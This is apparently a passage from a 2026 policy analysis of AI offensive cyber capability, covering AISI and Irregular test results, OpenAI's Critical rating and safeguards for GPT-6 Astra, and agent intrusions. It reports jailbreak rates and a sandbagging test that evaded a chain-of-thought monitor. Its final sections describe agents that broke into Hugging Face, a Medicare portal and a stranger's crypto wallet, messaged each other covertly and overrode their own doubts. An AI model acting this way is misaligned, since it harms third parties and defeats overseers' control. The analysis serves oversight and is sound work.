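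The result is more impressive because Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted route for a model to follow. Experts had tried to leave no way through, and nobody could have been certain beforehand that one existed. AISI said that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be:

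- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use.
- Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start.

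The missing safeguards greatly affect the residual-risk claim but have no bearing on the capability claim. The set-up error is a flaw, but it probably doesn't invalidate the test. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, that access was not enough to make the range easy. The absence of defenders is the most serious limitation for both claims.

Even so, the Zero Energy result strongly supports the third premise of the objection, that current models can find and exploit flaws in hardened targets with little human help. AISI said it supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Zero Energy had a hardened design, but large companies also spend heavily on monitoring their networks, and AISI did not test that defence.

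### The industrial-control range

The fourth premise, that such ability is enough for a catastrophe, depends more on operational technology than on office networks. AISI's cyber range for operational technology is called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026. It got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so AISI warned against concluding from the failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

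| AISI range | Model and date | Attempts that succeeded | Planted route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
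| Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | None | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra, December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | No |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 12 of 12 | No |

The Cooling Tower result predates both Astra models, so it may well understate what the strongest models can now do on that range. If the obstacle was mostly the IT part of the range, models that can take over Zero Energy would probably do better on Cooling Tower. But this is an inference from a different range, and skill with office networks may not fully carry over to industrial equipment.

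A simulated plant also leaves out much of what has limited real attacks, such as the differences between sites and the engineers who can restore operations by hand. The Cooling Tower result makes a serious attack on infrastructure more plausible, but it falls far short of showing that a model could cause thousands of deaths.

In a real attack on the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, the attacker used Claude to try to reach the utility's control systems. The attacker was already inside the office network, looking for data to steal, when Claude identified a gateway to the industrial side as a valuable target. The attacker told Claude to attack it, but the attempt failed because the utility managed its passwords reasonably well. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security firm, found no evidence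 that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

This failed attack shows how much a result on a cyber range can depend on the network's designers. An ordinary precaution stopped the attacker at the boundary, whereas Cooling Tower's designers had made sure that there was a way across. One failure doesn't show that water utilities are safe, especially from stronger models. An attacker's first motive also may not predict what they will target, since this one set out to steal data and became interested in the water system only after learning that it was within reach.

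### Attacks on real software

Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges. As Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular had sorted the challenges beforehand by how difficult it expected them to be:

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
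| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the models' performance well. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on all three lower levels. Irregular's predictions may reflect what is hard for human experts, which can differ a lot from what is hard for a model.

This makes the score of zero on Elite challenges harder to interpret. It could reflect a real limit on the model's ability, but there were probably few Elite challenges, because GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score was so close to its scores on the other three levels. If the percentages count solved challenges, at most about one in seven challenges was Elite. A later model might start solving Elite challenges with little warning, since Irregular's division between Hard and Elite may not match any gap in what models can do.

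GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and in mobile devices. Irregular has been reporting them to the relevant companies. The exploits varied in seriousness. One targeted a common browser in which the testers had turned off a major layer of protection, so an attacker would need another flaw to compromise the browser as most people use it. Another could alter text messages on an up-to-date phone, but only through an app that already had permission to read them.

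Irregular concluded that malicious use of GPT-6 Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but said the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

Irregular's finding and AISI's result can both be true because the two organizations tested different things. Even a well-designed company network can contain many products and settings, and an intruder needs only one workable path through them. A fully hardened product may offer much less to attack. GPT-6 Astra could therefore take over a hardened network but fail against the best-protected individual systems. Irregular's finding also applies only to GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

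Together, the two sets of results support a moderately strong version of the third premise. Current models can find new flaws in real software and can take over at least one hardened network without help. It is much more doubtful that they can do this to the best-protected systems in the world. Critical infrastructure includes some of those systems, but also many water companies and hospitals that are far from fully hardened.

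### How fast the tests are becoming too easy

AISI also tracks progress by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes when AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave the same rate for performance in some areas the next month. By February 2026 AISI had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, the length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value at the earlier rate and about 5.9 times at the later one.

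Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. It was hard to tell partly because AISI had few tasks that were difficult enough for these models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tasks can't measure the limit of its abilities.

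The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It fitted the trend to a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of about 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, the research organisation that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The similar result makes it less likely that the cyber trend is peculiar to AISI's tasks.

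A doubling time is useful for judging how quickly evidence goes out of date, but it is a poor tool for predicting catastrophe because nobody knows how long a catastrophic attack would take. In April, AISI doubted that it could draw any conclusions about well-defended networks. By December, models were beating a network that AISI had designed to be hard. A reassuring test result from six months ago is therefore weak evidence about today's strongest models.

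### How soon the same abilities can be downloaded

The highest-scoring models are closed, so their developers control access and can add safeguards, monitor users or withdraw a model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. Developers' safeguards can therefore keep a particular ability from attackers for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

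In July 2026 AISI put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases the estimate on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the ranges it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

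Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four on The Last Ones, so these prices don't show how much a successful attack would cost. But an attacker who doesn't mind failing could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

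OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match it between about March and June 2027. This is a rough extrapolation. AISI said its result did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models are a further jump. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed a third model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

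The lag between closed and open-weight models matters most for the residual-risk claim. Someone can reasonably argue that a closed model is safe to release because its safeguards work and its developer monitors its use, but that argument doesn't hold for an equally able model that strangers run on their own machines. Unless the lag grows, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare for an ability after it first appears in a closed model, and Anthropic's ledger of unfixed flaws suggests that many defenders will need longer.

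### From an empty range to a defended organisation

In April 2026 AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and staff or systems that respond in real time. Zero Energy had stronger controls than the earlier ranges but no active defenders, so its results don't show how well the Astra models would do against people trying to stop them.

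Defenders could make a large difference. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which gives a good security team a lot of time to notice something odd and disconnect the affected machines. Models on AISI's early ranges also faced no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that had to avoid detection might need to work more slowly or give up some options.

Irregular also has a set of smaller tests that covers network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection or other defences. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks and 100% on flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, which seems to be the skill that would matter most against live defenders, it scored 52%, almost the same as the older model's 51%.

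The evidence is thin because the set contains only 22 challenges. GPT-6 Astra also did far better than its predecessor on Irregular's long attack scenarios, in which a model must plan, adapt and recover from failures. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for its predecessor, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Recovering from setbacks would also be useful against a security team.

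Real organisations can also be easier targets than a range. Experts built Zero Energy from scratch in five months and tried to follow good practice. Many companies' networks have grown over decades and contain forgotten machines, old software and accounts with reused passwords. Even AISI, which employs security specialists and knows what AI models can do, had weaknesses in its own systems. Its staff found and fixed several real problems after spending two weeks using several models to search a staging copy of the institute's research platform. Staff worked alongside the models and nobody was trying to stop them, so this did not test an attack on a defended network.

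The British authorities issued a warning without waiting for a test with live defenders. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The warning is sensible even if the Astra models would usually lose to a good security team, because attempts are so cheap. At the median cost on Zero Energy, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks by GPT-6.2 Astra. If defenders stopped 95% of them, three would still succeed. Against a single company, fewer would probably succeed, since a team that had caught the first few attempts would be looking for the next. An attacker who targeted 60 different companies would avoid much of that problem, but would first have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or wait for a model that has none.

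## Developers' own verdicts on their most capable models

OpenAI's assessment of what Astra can do without safeguards is close to the outside testers'. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Defending both decisions requires a lot of trust in the safeguards, so OpenAI's reasons for the release matter as much to the moderate view as the rating does.

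### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that within days a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments, and possibly California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It rated later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, before assessing Astra in August.

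| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's verdict | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | High, for GPT-5.3-Codex | Released the model |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical, for Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Unchanged | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Restarted a large training run |
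| 1 September | Critical, for Astra | Announced limits on access to the model's advanced cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Critical | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI reached the August verdict after a few days of test results. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber concerns.

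The rating delayed OpenAI's research and led to new monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These burdens make the rating more believable than a boast. However, a reputation for dangerously capable models may help a company preparing to sell shares. The test results are better evidence of whether the rating is right than either of these incentives.

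### The evidence behind the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, gives the fullest account. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the part of a popular browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and must write a working exploit.

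A perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. ExploitBench also doesn't test whether a model can find flaws. Astra's training data may have included descriptions of some of these flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. The company reported that Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. It is unlikely to have recalled those two from its training data, since nobody had published them.

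In another internal test, OpenAI gave models 22 pieces of software similar to those it uses to contain its own AI systems. Astra broke 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days. OpenAI noted that its security also relies on further layers of protection around this software.

The most important evidence came from longer attempts to attack widely used, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the software's source code, then supervised it for safety and checked its results. They could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, though a human researcher working with an AI agent normally would.

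Astra took 29 hours to produce a full chain of exploits that broke through a browser's protective barrier and took control of the computer outside it. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

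OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws in the operating system attack, but according to the system card, it found several and needed only one for the finished exploit. The discrepancy doesn't affect the rating much, since the exploit worked by both accounts, but outsiders can't resolve it while OpenAI withholds the technical reports.

Real attackers often lack the source code that Astra had, but a separate test suggests that this would not hinder them much. Given four tries at each of 262 programs without source code, Astra fully worked out 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

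### Does Astra meet the Critical definition?

OpenAI has two tests for a Critical rating and did not say which one Astra had passed, but most of its evidence concerns the first, on zero-day exploits.

| Condition in the first test | Published evidence | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional exploits | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Yes |
| All severity levels | Very serious flaws exploited, but no breakdown by severity | Probably |
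| Many systems | One browser and one operating system, plus less protected software | Arguable |
| Hardened systems | The official browser release and a hardened operating system | Yes, though Irregular's results were weaker |
| Real-world systems | Current software, attacked in a laboratory | Yes for software, but not shown for organisations |
| Critical systems | General-purpose software, with no attack on industrial controls | Depends on the meaning of "critical" |
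| No human intervention | Experts gave no advice, but made one follow-up request | Very nearly |

The evidence for "many" is the weakest. Two expert-led successes are not many, so OpenAI must be counting other evidence or assuming that a model able to break these two products could break others like them. That assumption is reasonable because browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in general use. Irregular's tests add support, since Astra found zero-days in them, including one that let a stranger read and change data in a widely used database system.

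Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of the browser. The two may have defined "hardened" differently. Astra may also have needed the long time and dozens of AI helpers that OpenAI allowed it.

Irregular's sample of the hardest challenges was also very small. According to the system card, Astra scored zero in the Elite category, which contained only seven challenges. A model that could solve 30% of such challenges would fail all seven about 8% of the time. The result is decent evidence that Astra can't reliably break the best-defended products, but it doesn't rule out occasional success.

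OpenAI published less evidence for the second test, on new attack strategies. Finding a new flaw does not show that a model can invent a new way to run an attack, and the expert-led work did not involve taking over an organisation. AISI's Zero Energy result in December added some evidence, because Astra took over a whole network, but it is unclear whether Astra's strategies were "novel" in OpenAI's sense.

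On balance, the rating looks justified, because a model with this record would be hard to place at the same level as GPT-5.6 Sol. A strict reader could still object that OpenAI had shown "several" systems and not "many".

### How a Critical model could be released

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but it did not rule out releasing one. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, would then judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's leadership would make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

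OpenAI's halt was only partial. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks, including some of Astra's training. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. After 7 August, it stopped any Astra work that did not meet its new security rules but allowed other Astra training and testing to continue.

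Strictly read, the clause applies only when a model has reached Critical. OpenAI did not say until 1 September that Astra had reached it, and by then it considered its safeguards ready. A company could exploit this clause by continuing to develop a model and delaying the rating until its safeguards were finished. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so, since it applied its strictest security rules as soon as it could not rule out Critical. But its announcements don't make clear when it had specified the safeguards, so an outsider can't tell whether development should have stopped completely for part of August.

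OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, and the system card published with Astra, the first Critical model, used the old definitions. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company was still working on rules for the documents it thought should precede large training runs.

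### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI considered whether Astra might cause severe cyber harm through misuse by an attacker or through an unsanctioned action of its own. The misuse scenarios were a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that cost billions. The financial intrusion would fall well short of severe harm, so OpenAI was also guarding against some smaller disasters.

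The first safeguard is the model's refusal to help. OpenAI tested this with jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to do something it has been trained to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. OpenAI took half of the messages from an attacking system it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks. A failure rate of 8.5% would still be far too high if refusals were the only safeguard. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts.

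Other safeguards operate outside the model's refusals:

- Automated monitors check conversations and patterns of activity inside the model, and can block an answer.
- OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers risky, and may suspend or ban them.
- Only vetted users can get the model's more advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.
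- A separate monitor looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end the task.

The access limits make a large difference to people who use the model openly. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved building a demonstration exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. A vetted defender's account would therefore be valuable to a thief. OpenAI included stolen accounts in its threat scenarios and requires extra account security from individual members of the programme.

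OpenAI also tried to break the whole system. It used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for one part of its automated search for jailbreaks. It found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and said it had taken measures against them. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI acknowledged that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

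### Why OpenAI accepted the remaining risk

OpenAI gave no figure for the chance of severe harm. It argued that an attacker would have to defeat several safeguards, probably many times, to run a major operation. It also found that Astra resisted misuse and respected limits better than its predecessor. OpenAI believed that the safeguards already on its public products in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

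Defenders also stood to gain from the release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers have equally good tools. If open-weight models catch up within months, keeping Astra from everyone would waste some of that time. This is a good argument for giving the model to defenders, but a much weaker one for releasing it to the general public, who mostly don't maintain important software.

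Astra fails the jailbreak test about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each failure could give an attacker a much more capable assistant, so the overall risk could have gone up or down. Several layers of protection are more reassuring, as long as a method that gets past one layer doesn't usually get past the others. OpenAI trained some of its safeguards separately to make shared failures less likely.

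OpenAI's framework also lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to announce this publicly, and it did not do so in either of its September announcements about Astra. Its case for the release therefore depends on the safeguards being good enough in themselves, which is a stronger claim than saying that Astra adds little to an existing danger.

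### What critics said

Much of the outside comment came before the release and concerned the pause. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Her support for the pause is not an endorsement of releasing Astra 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical.

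Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a real effort. But he told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify its models' alignment. Both concerns apply to Astra, since OpenAI was judging its own safeguards while preparing to list its shares.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputed this, saying the team remained. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. These departures are a reason to want more outside checking, though they don't show that the Astra decision was wrong.

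OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt some users' legitimate work, even on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If the interruptions annoy enough paying customers, OpenAI will have a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards. It has already said it will keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

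OpenAI's own tests give critics some of their best evidence. One safeguard is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this safeguard has become less reliable. In a test of dangerous knowledge, researchers told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably.

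A model that hides its abilities only lowers its scores, so this behaviour weakens reassuring results, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra fell below High in AI self-improvement. It gives no reason to think that the Critical rating was too high. OpenAI found the behaviour by asking for it, so the worry so far is mostly about what Astra could do if it tried.

### Anthropic's limited release and Risk Report

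Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it has never had to announce that a Claude model crossed one. It showed its concern about Claude Mythos Preview by giving access only to the organisations in Project Glasswing. In June 2026 Anthropic released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

In practice this was similar to OpenAI's treatment of Astra, because both companies gave defenders access to abilities they kept from the public. Anthropic's June statement about how hard it was to break the safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 relies on the same kind of reasoning, because the strength of the safeguards would hardly have mattered if Anthropic had thought the models harmless without them.

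The two companies disagreed more openly about pausing. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models it could not adequately control, but dropped that commitment in February. In its revised policy, it argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. That could be true, but any developer could make the same argument at almost any level of risk.

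Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August rated none of its main threats above "low". Those threats do not include hacking by criminals or spies, so the ratings do not rule out serious danger from an attacker using Claude.

In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe hidden fault that affected all its behaviour. The "low" rating therefore depends a good deal on such a fault being very unlikely.

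The Next Web reported that for eleven months Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for cybersecurity readers, notes that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. The filters were not cyber safeguards, and contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public. Still, the disclosure is awkward for any argument that relies on safeguards, because a company can't count on one that may be off for most of a year without anyone realising.

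Anthropic deserves some credit for revealing this. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called some of the new information "rather alarming" but was still moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He added that his reassurance assumed Anthropic was not leaving out the worst.

### Google DeepMind's verdict

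In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the early-warning level for its cyber threshold but not the threshold itself. That verdict is old, so it is weak evidence about Google's current models. The threshold also depended partly on expected harm, so Google DeepMind could place a model as skilled as Astra below it without disagreeing with OpenAI about the model's abilities.

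### What remains of the capability claim

OpenAI's rating doesn't strictly refute the capability claim, because breaking a browser falls far short of causing severe harm. Someone could still argue that backups, alert security teams and the difficulty of misusing industrial equipment would stop an attacker with an unrestricted Astra.

But all these obstacles would have to hold for many possible attackers and targets. Astra can find unpatched flaws in some of the world's most widely used software in a day or two. An attacker who used several of these flaws in a self-spreading program might do far more damage than NotPetya, which spread without a zero-day. Nobody has shown that the damage would reach $200 billion, but there is also no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't.

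The capability claim is now hard to maintain for the strongest models. It is still plausible for weaker ones, including most of the models that attackers are known to have used. People who hold the moderate view about Astra or Mythos therefore have to rely on the residual-risk claim, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from the companies that sell the models.

### What outsiders can check

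Outsiders can check the evidence about ability fairly well. AISI and Irregular have run their own tests, and OpenAI has been reporting the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. Once patches are public, researchers should be able to judge how serious many of those flaws were.

Safeguards are harder for outsiders to assess. Anyone with an account can try to get around the public version of Astra's refusals, and a widely shared jailbreak would soon show that they had failed. But the full safeguards report that OpenAI's leaders used for their decision is private, partly because it could help attackers. Outsiders can't see how often the monitors miss misuse or how quickly OpenAI acts against dangerous accounts.

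AISI's assessment of whether monitors could keep track of Astra was limited. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test directly whether it would succeed. The institute had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, the setting that matters most for a cyberattack.

Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The reports cover all the company's public models, but Anthropic decides which internal models are risky enough to include.

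METR's outside review of the August report's misalignment section was fairly light. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced an arrangement that gives independent evaluators more access to information.

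## Intrusions that AI agents made without being told to

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real systems without being told to. Some were taking hacking tests and went outside them, and at least one was only researching medical spending. Refusals, account bans and customer vetting are meant to stop people with bad intentions, but these cases involved no malicious customer.

These intrusions bear on the objection's fifth premise, that safeguards, access limits and attackers' aims don't make a catastrophe unlikely. Attackers' limited aims can't reduce the risk when there is no attacker. Limiting public access to a model also does little, because the agents in these cases were mostly running inside the organisation that built or tested the model. Safety then depends on the model's own tendencies and on how well people contain and monitor it.

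### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. Each task in the test is a capture-the-flag challenge that requires the agent to exploit a particular known flaw in real software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without many of the safeguards used in its public products. It intended most of the agents to work alone and without internet access.

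Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents that got stuck found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used the service to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among those 198.

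Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

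The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on other services, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts.

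OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company had missed earlier signs. In late May, one team saw an agent leaving messages and using the internet against the rules, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't grasp what this meant.

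Breaking into Hugging Face also could not have raised the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answer to any task, although OpenAI had at first described them as looking for test solutions. They were mostly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating.

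Many agents described the attack as out of scope or unethical in their written reasoning, then joined it. A few declined to take part. One stopped because of its doubts, then resumed after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. They warned that the model made errors and could have misled them, since the same model had taken part in the attack. Their account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than their finding that the break-in happened.

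OpenAI has some evidence that its ordinary safeguards would have helped. In a later test, it found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual set-up and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a different one.

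### The Medicare portal and other websites

The breach of an Australian government website is in one way more worrying, because the agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual public safeguards tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

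OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of old training and test runs. It waited until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, to email the agency responsible, and used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later.

The harm was small. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system had "not been in any way compromised". That is hard to accept. According to OpenAI's email, the agent had made the server carry out its instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file, so it evidently had more access than it used.

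OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents of this general kind by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. Another agent found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task. Both agents considered in their reasoning whether their actions were ethical or allowed, and the second concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

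Nineteen is probably a large undercount. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity by 26 September, though many of those cases may have been trivial. Other developers have had problems too. By August, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

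### The British institute's test

AISI had its own incident in late July while comparing two cyber ranges. The comparison used seven models and 122 runs, with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the test's limits, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

That is 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference may exaggerate how much worse Mythos 5 behaves, because the runs weren't independent. One agent carried out much of the activity and left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

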